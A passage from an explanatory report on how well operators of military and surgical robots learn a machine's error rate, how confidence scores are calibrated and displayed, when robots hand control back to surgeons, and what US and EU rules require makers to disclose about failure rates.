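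Understating a machine's reliability to be on the safe side would protect its maker's reputation better than it would protect patients, because a surgeon who permanently underrates a good machine may have less reason to choose it for patients it could help. The operators in the warehouse did not act on their low opinion of the aid, but they had no other method they could try without losing something.

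### Learning the error rate by using the machine

Schuler attributes much of his result to feedback. After every ten-second round, the students learned whether they had been right, and this let those without figures perform about as well as those who had them. His uninformed group came from an earlier experiment, in which he gave students detectors of differing quality and no figures. They adjusted their responses to alerts and silences separately, depending on how often each was right, and their behaviour tended to settle at around 50 rounds or later.

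Simple statistics suggest why learning takes about that long. If someone has seen n alerts and a share p of them were right, the 95% margin of error on that share is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a detector's alerts are right 67% of the time, a person who estimates that rate by counting correct alerts has a margin of error of 18 percentage points after 25 alerts, which is too wide to distinguish the detector from one that is right 80% of the time. After 60 alerts the margin is 12 points, just narrow enough to tell them apart. Few people keep count while tracking a moving circle, and even a perfect count of 60 alerts gives a worse estimate than reading "67%" on a screen before the first round.

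People also seem to learn how reliable a machine is more slowly than the statistics would allow. Schuler describes two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people used an automated aid to classify vessels in a maritime simulation. In the 2022 study, the aid's reliability switched between 55% and 95% in some conditions. People who started with the poor aid increased their use slowly after it improved, while those who started with the good aid cut their use more sharply after it got worse. In the 2023 study, where aids were 60% or 90% reliable, people initially used the aid too little and adjusted slowly. Giving them an accurate figure at the start could in principle have prevented this early underuse, but neither study tested that, as Schuler describes them.

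Soldiers with real experience of aircraft have not clearly learned faster. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 22 US Army drone operators flew a one-hour mission in the Army's own simulator, with a target identification system that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The researchers wanted the difference in accuracy to produce a clear difference in trust, but it did not do so on two standard trust questionnaires. Operators with the better system did agree more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. With only 11 operators in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

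Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found a similar result for behaviour. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, did four simulated tasks at once and could hand any of them to the automation. Each aviator completed two five-minute trials with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. They used it about equally at both levels. Their questionnaire ratings of trust also did not predict how much they used the automation, in contrast to what Wang and colleagues found. Greater use was associated with better scores, so the aviators had something to gain from judging well how much to use it.

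These two experiments varied the machine's reliability, but neither compared operators who knew its error rate with operators who did not, so they do not show whether stating the rate would have changed how the operators behaved. They do show that trained people can work with a machine for minutes or even an hour without clearly responding to a threefold difference in its error rate. The Army would be taking a risk if it relied on operators to learn the error rate from a short trial of new equipment.

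Expertise could also affect how people respond to a reliability figure. Schuler notes that his students were novices, and cites Sanchez and colleagues' (2014) finding that experts are less likely to follow imperfect automation, especially when they can do the task by hand. An experienced surgeon who hears that a robot fails once in 200 operations will probably compare that with her own record, while a student in a drone game has no record to compare it with.

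### After a person has seen the machine fail

An operator may see a machine work well for weeks and then make one serious mistake. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a study of this situation, led by Julia Wright. Participants watched simulated soldiers and a small ground robot move through a training course together. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot occasionally misinterpreted one and did the wrong thing.

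People who had seen the robot make an error rated it as less reliable afterwards, even if it made no more errors, and their ratings recovered slowly. They also reported less trust in the robot and remained less confident in their own judgement of it than people who had never seen it fail. The robot always explained its actions and their expected outcome, and in some trials it also explained its underlying logic. This extra detail raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information, and it did not remove the effect of the error.

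People may be right to rate a robot lower after it makes an error. Suppose two people each watch a robot handle 20 events, and both start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If the first sees no errors, her best estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 22, or about 5%. If the second sees one error, his is 2 in 22, or about 9%. He should think the robot less reliable than she does, and a few more successes shouldn't fully restore his opinion. The study shows that the effect lasts, but the Army's account does not show that people lowered their ratings more than the evidence justified.

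Knowing the failure rate could lead operators to give less weight to a single error. Suppose both people had known beforehand that the robot failed in 50 of 1,000 test events. After their 20 events, the first should put the failure rate at 5.0% and the second at 5.1%. The error would barely change the second person's estimate, because they expected about one failure in 20 events. This works only if the tests resembled the course the robot is now on. If the robot failed on something the tests had left out, the operator would be right to lose confidence in the figure as well as in the robot.

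It is uncertain whether people would react this calmly. Wright's participants received explanations of the robot's reasoning rather than a failure rate, and they rated the robot without having to depend on it. Dzindolet and colleagues found that an explanation protected trust after errors, but theirs covered why the aid might err, which amounts to a warning, whereas Wright's robot explained why it had chosen its actions. An operator who has been warned about errors may take the first one as confirmation of the warning. There is no such protection when a robot gives a confident account of its reasoning and then gets the event wrong.

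### Where experience comes too late

Telling people the error rate seems to have helped when they could not easily learn it themselves, as in Wang and colleagues' shooting task. It added little in Schuler's game, where players got the answer every ten seconds. This suggests that disclosure matters most for machines that rarely fail or whose failures are discovered late, which include many weapons and medical robots.

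When a machine rarely fails, its operators usually can't learn the failure rate from their own experience. If 100 surgeons each use a robot 100 times and it fails once in 1,000 uses, there will be about ten failures, and about 90 of the surgeons will never see one. Those surgeons can't tell this robot from one that fails once in 100,000 uses. Only someone who collects reports from all 100 can establish the rate, and the surgeons can learn it only if that person tells them. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 were in this position, since each knew at most about its own accidents.

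Feedback can also be missing when failures are common. A crew that fires on a track at long range may not learn for days what it hit. If a detector misses a tumour, the patient may not have symptoms for a year, and by then the radiologist has read thousands of other scans. Operators who check only alerts will find out about false alarms but not about misses, so they may come to trust the machine too much when it gives no alert.

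When a machine can kill, its operators may learn of an error only through the harm it causes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 learned only after two men were dead that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Schuler's students could safely learn from their mistakes over 50 rounds because they lost at most a few points for each one.

Training can supply some of the missing experience, because crews can work through many simulated failures in an afternoon without hurting anyone. But trainers and experimenters usually make dangerous events much more frequent than they are in service, since a realistic exercise might include none. A crew that sees a false missile track every hour in training will learn what one looks like, but may also come to expect them too often and hesitate over a real missile. The trainers would also have to tell the crew how often false tracks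 occur in service.

Researchers have not tested the inference as well as its importance deserves. A direct test would use one task and independently vary whether people know the error rate and whether they learn the outcome of each decision at once, after a delay or never. If the inference is right, the benefit of disclosure should grow as feedback gets scarcer. Schuler varied only whether people knew the error rate. Comparing his result with Wang and colleagues' is a poor substitute, because one study used a tracking game with photographs and the other a shooting task, and they measured success differently. None of the disclosure experiments described here involved a surgeon with a patient or a soldier with a live weapon, and their machines failed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, far more often than any hospital would tolerate in a surgical robot. Telling operators that a machine fails once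 in 1,000 cases might reassure them so much that they stop watching it.

An inaccurate figure is also more dangerous when operators get little feedback. The warehouse workers who heard that their aid was 90% reliable found out within a day that it wasn't. A surgeon who hears that a robot fails once in 10,000 operations, when it fails once in 1,000, could use it for years without reason to doubt the figure.

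## Can a robot say when it is likely to be wrong?

A surgeon who knows that a robot fails once in 1,000 operations still doesn't know whether it will fail in today's operation. To judge that, she needs system confidence, the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct in a single case. Many machines already calculate something similar, because image-classification programs normally give every possible label a score. But a score of 90% doesn't always mean that the answer is right 90% of the time.

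### What 90% confidence should mean

A neural network that sorts radar tracks into aircraft and missiles produces a raw score for each label. A formula called softmax turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100, and the higher percentage serves as the network's confidence in its answer. With two labels, the result depends only on the gap d between the raw scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

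A gap of 2.2 gives 90% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Nothing in the formula refers to how often the network has actually been right, so testers have to find that out separately. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a perfectly calibrated robot as one for which, at every level of confidence c,

P(success | confidence = c) = c

Suppose testers collect 100 outputs that a network gave with 90% confidence and find that 70 are right. The network was overconfident by 20 percentage points on these outputs. Bad luck cannot plausibly explain the gap, because a calibrated network would nearly always get between 84 and 96 right. The test suggests that the network gets between about 60% and 79% of such outputs right.

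If the display shows 90% confidence but only 70% of the robot's outputs are correct, an operator who believes it will skip checks that are worth making. Suppose the operator loses 15 points for each check and 100 for each uncaught error. Checking is then worthwhile at 70% accuracy but not at 90%. An operator who accepts 100 outputs unchecked loses 3,000 points, compared with 1,500 for checking them all.

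To describe calibration over the whole range, testers sort outputs into bins by confidence and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error. If the same network also produced 300 outputs with 60% confidence and 180 of them were right, the second bin has no gap, and the error is

(100/400) × 20 + (300/400) × 0 = 5 percentage points

The network is off by 20 points in the bin where an operator is most likely to accept its answer, even though its overall error is only five points.

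Results for a drone detector in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) show how an average can hide such differences. Versions that combined several sources of evidence had calibration errors of about 5.5 to 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 for a version that used infrared alone. On the validation images, nearly all outputs had confidence near either 55% or 100%. The outputs near 55% came from harder images, and in that group the infrared version was overconfident while the combined versions were underconfident. Someone deciding whether to shoot at a faint object especially needs to know how the detector errs in that group.

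Even when confidence is well calibrated, it helps an operator judge individual outputs only if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a detector that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every output is perfectly calibrated, but the operator cannot use that confidence to tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong.

### Recalibration

Developers can correct overconfidence without retraining the network. They test the system on set-aside cases with known answers, and if outputs marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, they make it display 70% instead. To correct the whole range of confidence scores, they can fit a rising series of steps (isotonic regression) or a smooth S-shaped curve (Platt scaling). The system still gets 30 of every 100 such outputs wrong, but the operator has a better idea of how many errors to expect.

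Recalibration works only if the cases that developers set aside for it resemble the ones the machine will encounter. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) examines networks adapted to a new setting that has no labelled data, as might happen when a hospital installs a new scanner. It finds that existing methods still calibrate on data from the old setting and so overestimate accuracy in the new one. It proposes estimating the network's accuracy directly from the new, unlabelled data, but the calibration can then be only as good as that estimate.

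*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a test on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved a detector's calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another test, on a different collection of road images, a detector erred mostly by missing objects. A detector displays nothing when an object's score falls below its threshold, so the operator gets neither an alert nor a low-confidence warning.

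Recalibration can even do harm when data are scarce, as they probably would be for an enemy's newest vehicle. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared calibration methods on MSTAR, a collection of 3,671 radar images used in research on target recognition. Isotonic regression and one other method improved calibration little or made it worse.

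In medicine, experts may disagree about the right answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats such disagreement as a neglected source of calibration error. If three of five radiologists call a shadow a tumour and the developers record only the majority answer, a network that reports 99% confidence in that answer looks well calibrated, even though two of the five would dispute it. The paper also cites Kompa and colleagues, who argue that medical image classifiers are consistently overconfident even after recalibration.

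### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

An error is more dangerous when the robot reports high confidence, because low confidence would have given the operator a reason to look again. Networks are prone to confident errors when their input is unlike their training data. A network trained only on aircraft and missiles has no label for "neither", so it has to divide 100% between those two labels even when the radar has picked up a flock of birds. The gap between its raw scores may be as large for the birds as for a real missile, in which case it reports the same confidence for both.

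Testing may not reveal that a network is overconfident about unfamiliar objects. Suppose it gives 1,000 outputs with 95% confidence. Of these, 960 concern familiar objects, and it gets 912 (95%) right. The other 40 concern unfamiliar objects, and it gets 20 (50%) right. Overall, 93.2% of the outputs are right, so the network seems almost perfectly calibrated. Recalibrating on these results would lower the displayed confidence only from 95% to 93%, which is too small a change to alert operators to the problem.

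Researchers have found this overconfidence in several settings. In *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), competing programs for labelling satellite images were overconfident where cloud hid the ground, while the paper's own program stayed close to calibrated. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* cites a study by Ovadia and colleagues in which several popular methods for estimating uncertainty became significantly less well calibrated when the data changed. A designer who adds one of these methods therefore also needs to test it on the kinds of change that the machine is likely to encounter.

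### Disagreement among several models

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks for the same task, each starting from different random settings, and measure how much they disagree. Training pushes them towards the same answer on familiar inputs, but their answers can differ more on unfamiliar ones. The system uses the average of the networks' answers as its own and the spread as its uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs a single network several times on each input, switching off different random parts each time.

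In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Thompson, Koe and colleagues used five networks to control a surgical robot in the laboratory. The robot had to move pieces of chicken and beef into a required shape. It succeeded in all 20 attempts when the task resembled its training, but in only one of 15 attempts with a poor grip, an unfamiliar shape or a goal that needed several kinds of movement in sequence. The version that used dropout failed all ten attempts at the familiar task, so the researchers abandoned it.

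The amount of disagreement among the five networks, which is the standard measure, predicted failed attempts poorly. The researchers instead used the change in disagreement from one step to the next, which predicted them much better. They learned this only by running 30 attempts on the real robot, so a developer who had relied on the standard measure might have built a warning that seldom worked.

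The method assumes that networks disagree when they are wrong. Thompson and colleagues trained all five networks on the same simulated, box-shaped object. If real tissue tears under a force that the simulated object could withstand, all five may agree on a movement that injures the patient. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that ensembles have generally given better-calibrated uncertainty estimates than other methods. Ensembles also need more computing and take longer to produce an answer, a disadvantage for a machine that has to react quickly.

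### Distance from the training data

A system can also check whether an input resembles its training data, regardless of the answer it gives. Developers convert each training image into a list of numbers. The system converts each new image the same way and measures its distance from the nearest training images. Developers choose a cutoff, such as the distance that only 1% of familiar test images exceed, and the system warns the operator about any image beyond it.

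*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) found that its program's confidence fell as readings moved further from the training data, and that accuracy improved when the least confident predictions were left out. That is encouraging, but mistakes by combat and medical robots are more likely to kill people than wrong emissions estimates are, and combat robots may also face enemies who try to deceive them.

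A check that treats inputs far from the training data as dangerous can flag harmless inputs and miss dangerous ones. It may flag a surgical drape because the colour is new, and miss a rare bile duct because it looks almost normal. An enemy builds a decoy tank to look familiar, so the better the decoy, the less likely the check is to flag it.

### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Developers start with n cases that they did not use for training and whose answers they know. For each, they take the probability that the network gave to the right label and subtract it from 1, so that a high score means the network did badly. To have the set contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take as their cutoff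 the score at position

(n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

With 99 cases, that is the 90th score. If it is 0.8, the system from then on includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 20%. A track that scores 97% for aircraft produces the set "aircraft". One that scores 70% for aircraft, 25% for missile and 5% for drone produces "aircraft or missile", so the crew can see that the system has not ruled out a missile.

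The guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated, which is the method's main attraction, but it requires new cases to come from the same mixture as the 99 old ones. That assumption fails if an enemy changes tactics or a hospital begins to treat sicker patients.

The guarantee also applies to all cases taken together, not to each kind separately. If 5% of tracks are missiles, the system could leave "missile" out of the set for every one of them and still include the correct label 95% of the time. Developers can calculate a separate cutoff for each label, but then they need enough examples of each, including the rare ones. High guarantees also require many test cases. With fewer than 999, this procedure can guarantee 99.9% only if the system includes every label every time.

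### A forecast of success

A robot performing a task makes many small decisions, but its supervisor mainly wants to know whether the whole attempt will work. *VLAConf* (2026) describes a program that predicts this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The program uses everything the robot has observed since the attempt began. It scores each step by how closely the situation matches recordings of successful attempts, combines the scores so far, and converts the result into a calibrated probability of success. This probability changes as the robot works, and the paper notes that failures often become visible only after the robot has started.

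The method works only if failing attempts look different from successful ones while there is still time to intervene. A robot that has clipped the wrong tube might continue through steps that look normal. False alarms are also possible. The gallbladder robot in *SRT-H* corrected itself six times per procedure on average, and a model trained only on smooth demonstrations might predict failure each time.

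*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that these models were miscalibrated and proposed two remedies that need little computation. One averages the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. The other applies Platt scaling separately to each part of the robot's movement. Both adjust the confidence the supervisor sees but do not address how the supervisor will use it.

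Some robots could forecast their chance of success before they start. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, imagines an unmanned ground vehicle trying to leave a road network without being caught by a pursuer. The vehicle tells its operator the probability that its plan will succeed, and the operator can approve the plan, reject it or ask for a more cautious one. A planner could estimate that probability by simulating the escape 1,000 times and counting the successes. The estimate would be reliable only if the simulated pursuer behaved like the real one, which the vehicle's sensors detect only occasionally.

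### Graded alarms

The simplest way to show confidence is to give an alarm more levels than just on and off. Sorkin and colleagues proposed this in 1988. A graded alarm might give a "caution" when a target is possible and a "warning" when it is likely.

The hypothetical detector on the quiet road gave 68 alerts, of which 19 were right. Suppose that a graded version, no more accurate than the original, divided the same alerts into 20 warnings, 15 of them right, and 48 cautions, four of them right. A crew with time to check only 20 alerts would find 15 hostile vehicles by checking the warnings, but only five or six, on average, by picking 20 ungraded alerts at random.

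*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) tested graded alarms on people doing several tasks at once. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an article in *Cognitive Research*, lists this study among those that found graded alarms had benefits over ordinary ones. Du and colleagues add that people in such studies generally trust and follow an alert more when the system marks it as more likely to be true.

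### Pilots in icing conditions

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the network was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the network's confidence.

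The pilots who saw live confidence displays had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. This is the strongest evidence that confidence displays can prevent accidents, although the accidents were simulated and each group had only 15 pilots.

The display was unusually informative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the network's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting low-confidence advice, which was wrong three times out of four, and some reported doing so.

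### Where confidence displays did not help

The 2024 experiment used a weaker signal. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right.

When the display showed that the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and reported a heavier workload. Overall, students who saw the aid's confidence were no more accurate than those who did not.

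This is partly because even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so a student with no other information should always have followed it. Following all the advice would have been right in 75% of missions. Following only the highly confident advice, and choosing the other vehicle the rest of the time, would have been right in 65%, since the two levels were about equally common. Low confidence was therefore only a reason to look more closely at the advice, whereas in the icing simulator it was a good reason to reject it.

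Checking the low-confidence advice more closely could still have helped the students, because about 20 of the roughly 25 wrong recommendations the aid gave in every 100 missions came with the lower confidence level. But the students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do, so they could examine all the advice anyway. The article suggests that confidence levels may be more useful to people who are also busy with another task, as participants were in the studies that favoured graded alarms. That would apply to most air-defence crews, but nobody has yet tested the suggestion with this task.

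Showing students how the aid reached its advice improved their accuracy. They accepted correct advice more often and decided faster, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

In a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues, which Du and colleagues summarise, people looked at simulated sonar returns and decided whether each contained a target. Rings on the display showed how likely a target was. The rings did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise.

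One reason may be that people are poor at combining a machine's estimate with what they see. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and then displayed an aid's confidence that a target was present. The confidence was perfectly calibrated, so 18 of every 24 images marked 75% contained a target. The table gives the results for clear images, with the last two columns calculated from the students' average answers and the number of targets.

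| Displayed confidence | Images with a target, of 24 | "Target" answers, of 24 | False alarm rate | Answers that were right | Right if students had only followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 70% | 75% |

The students reported a target about as often as the aid's confidence warranted, at least at 75% and 50%, but they often chose the wrong images. When the aid showed 75%, they would have done better to answer "target" every time. An ideal combination of the aid and their own eyesight would have been right more than 75% of the time, because they got 62% right even when the aid favored neither answer.

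Spain and Bliss regard the increase in false alarms at high confidence as a drawback of the display and compare it to automation bias. Part of the increase was reasonable, since a person who knows that three images in four contain a target should answer "target" more readily. The effect of the aid's description is harder to defend. Some students were told that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete. When the images were blurred and the aid showed both groups 50% confidence, the first group reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images and the second in 12.8. An army that praises its equipment in training may change how its crews read a confidence display.

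*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) also found that people combined an aid's judgements with their own far less well than they could have. They performed about equally well whether the aid gave a graded judgement or a plain yes or no. A second study by the same researchers, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested other formats, including percentages and odds such as 39 to 1, and these did not help either. Better graphics alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

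### Handing control back

A surgical robot can respond to low confidence by stopping and asking a person to take over, so the surgeon doesn't have to interpret a percentage. Thompson and colleagues tested this in 40 attempts with chicken and beef. Without human help, the robot would have succeeded in 19 (47.5%). They report a 95% success rate with requests for help, but this matches their counts only if every human takeover counts as a success.

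The robot could base its requests on disagreement about where to move, disagreement about how to rotate, or either. The counts show what each choice would have meant for the surgeon:

| Signal | Requests for help | Needed | Needless | Failures without a request | Robot succeeded alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 23 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Rotation | 27 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Either | 29 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

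With the position signal, the robot completed 15 of the 40 attempts alone, so the 95% is the result for a team in which a person did more than half the work. The signal still improved safety, because the robot failed without warning only twice instead of 21 times.

A needless request also carries a risk, as Thompson and colleagues recognise. It may distract a surgeon who is looking after another patient or another robot. They propose choosing the signal that minimises

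unannounced failures + q × needless requests

where q is the chance that a needless request causes a failure somewhere else. The position signal scores 2 + 4q and the "either" signal scores 1 + 9q, so "either" is better only if q is below 20%. A surgeon sitting at the controls with nothing else to do would probably prefer it. A surgeon supervising five robots might not.

The robot in this test would have failed in more than half of its attempts. No hospital would use such a robot, but most requests from a more reliable one would be needless. Suppose a robot fails once in 100 attempts and the position signal works as well as it did in the laboratory. In 1,000 attempts, the robot would warn of about nine of the ten failures but also make about 208 needless requests. Only 4% of its requests would be justified, for the same reason that most alerts on the quiet road were false. A surgeon who had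 answered 20 needless requests in a row might well hesitate before answering the next.

### Time to take over

A warning is useful only if it gives the operator time to notice it, work out what is happening, take the controls and act before the harm occurs. Suppose that this takes a surgeon five seconds, and that a forecast detects 60% of failures ten seconds ahead and 95% of them two seconds ahead. She can rely on having enough time to respond to only 60% of failures. The 95% figure is of little use to her unless the developer also reports how early the warnings come.

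Machines that can stop safely are much less affected. Empleo and colleagues trained an ensemble to push a needle through simulated tissue and designed it to return control to the surgeon when the situation was unlike its training. A separate safeguard, called a control barrier function, keeps the robot's movements within limits the designers set, without waiting for anyone to respond. It prevents the robot from pulling the needle out and tearing the wound even if the ensemble fails to recognise an unfamiliar situation. They tested both in a simulator by dropping the needle and moving the camera, but a simulator does not show how quickly a tired surgeon takes over from a robot that has worked well all morning.

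A crew facing an incoming missile has little time to check a warning. For the Tornado shot down in 2003, the Ministry of Defence put the Patriot crew's time to decide at about a minute, and Hawley put it at less than ten seconds. If the crew had received a low-confidence warning and needed 40 seconds to confirm the track by radio, the warning might have saved the aircraft if the ministry was right, but would have been useless if Hawley was. An army therefore has to decide beforehand what the system will do if confidence is low and nobody answers in time.

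## What must the makers of medical robots disclose?

A surgeon seldom does enough operations to learn how often a rare failure happens, so she depends on the robot's maker to tell her. US law has no general rule requiring makers to tell surgeons how often their robots fail. From August 2028, the European Union will require makers of devices that rely on AI to include accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Both the US and the EU already require makers to report serious harm and act on dangerous faults, so a surgeon is more likely to hear of a failure after it has hurt somebody than to learn its rate beforehand.

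### Evidence before sale

The FDA clears most medical devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A maker can do this without establishing how often the device fails. The older device may itself have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, as Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. A device with no older equivalent can go through the De Novo procedure, in which the FDA assesses its risks afresh. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the strictest of the three.

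Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 went through the FDA's 510(k) pathway and five through its De Novo pathway. Only 19 (39%) came with data from clinical testing. Six of the seven robots with any autonomy had such data, compared with 13 of the 42 that work only under the surgeon's continuous control. The three most autonomous robots mill bone for joint replacements, guide needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. One of the other four removes prostate tissue with a jet of water.

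Makers had clinical data for nearly all the robots that do part of the work themselves, which is reassuring, but a clinical trial can be too small to show how often a robot fails.

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that these machines need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues argue that the term no longer describes robots that plan and carry out steps automatically. Under the FDA's definition the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure, even though he or she may not know how often the machine fails.

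After the FDA clears a robot, the surgeon can usually find a summary of the maker's application on the FDA's website. Instead of publishing a summary, the maker may promise to send its safety information, minus trade secrets, to anyone who asks. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning on their websites but did not mention it in the FDA summary. A surgeon who compared the two could not tell whether the FDA had reviewed any learned software.

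### What goes into an American manual

US regulations require the labelling of a prescription device, including its manual, to give the information a practitioner needs to use it safely, including hazards, side effects and precautions. There is no general requirement to state how often each hazard occurs. A manual could warn that a robot's arm may stop during surgery without stating whether this happens once in 50 operations or once in 50,000.

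The FDA requires more disclosure for some other products. Labelling for laboratory tests must include performance characteristics, such as sensitivity and specificity, where appropriate. For certain programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images, the labelling must summarise the program's test results. A surgical robot's manual may not include a failure rate, although the FDA could set similar conditions for these robots and sometimes attaches special conditions when it clears a new type of device.

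Training could fill some of the gaps in the manual, but the FDA does not accredit surgeons' training and leaves it to makers, hospitals and the profession. A maker that trains its own customers knows the robot's faults better than anyone, but it has a reason to play them down because it wants to sell robots. Lee and colleagues note that the FDA expects surgeons to keep up their training across models, so surgeons who work with several need this information for each one.

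In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies define transparency as how clearly a maker communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The principles followed a January paper by FDA staff, *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024). According to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*, the staff noted that few AI products came with an explanation of their algorithms that consumers could understand.

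The definition includes performance, so it comes closer to reliability disclosure than standards that cover only why a machine made its decisions. The principles also encourage makers to tell users when an update changes a device. But they are voluntary and do not specify which figures to report, so a maker could reasonably claim to follow them without publishing a hit rate.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software is much more specific. It covers a product's whole life, from design to maintenance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It recommends that the labelling state the device's performance measures, describe the data behind them, and explain known limitations. It also recommends that makers examine performance in relevant patient groups, and includes an example of a "model card", a short standard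 summary of what a model does and how well.

This guidance was apparently still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on its B-list, the second tier of priorities for the fiscal year that ended in September. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* counted 48 comments on the draft, some of which questioned whether it should cover every kind of AI. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two large trade associations called the draft partly redundant with existing FDA guidance.

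The draft would not cover robots without AI. The FDA's 2026 list describes separate guidance on robotically-assisted surgical devices as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that AI and surgical robots were both among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance would not bind makers, who may satisfy the underlying law in another way. Most would probably follow it anyway, because departing from it invites questions from the reviewers who decide on clearance.

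The FDA is also considering a change that could at first leave surgeons with less certain reliability figures. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which can vary in its outputs and may perform several tasks. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, a form of staged deployment. This would make disclosure more important, because the first surgeons to use such a device would need to know that nobody has yet measured its failure rate well, and later ones would need the monitoring results.

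### European instructions for use

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires more than the general American rule. Instructions for use must include the device's performance characteristics, its remaining risks, any special training users need, and precautions in case the device malfunctions. If the device has a measuring function, the maker must state its claimed accuracy. The regulation also prohibits makers from misleading users by failing to inform them of a likely risk. But "performance characteristics" is a broad term, and a maker could plausibly meet the requirement by giving a robotic arm's precision in millimetres without stating how often the arm stops.

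The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover robustness, meaning how well the system copes with errors and faults, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as is generally the case for surgical robots.

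These articles would require makers to disclose much of what an operator needs, such as a warning that accuracy falls when blood covers the camera. But they leave the choice of metric largely to the maker, who could declare a detector's overall accuracy and omit its predictive values. The articles also apply only to AI systems. Surgeons still rely on the Medical Device Regulation for information about robots that merely copy their hand movements, and about the mechanical arms of robots that use AI.

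The maker must give the instructions to the "deployer", which will normally be the hospital. The Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the surgeon should get the accuracy figures in some form, but this depends on the hospital passing them on.

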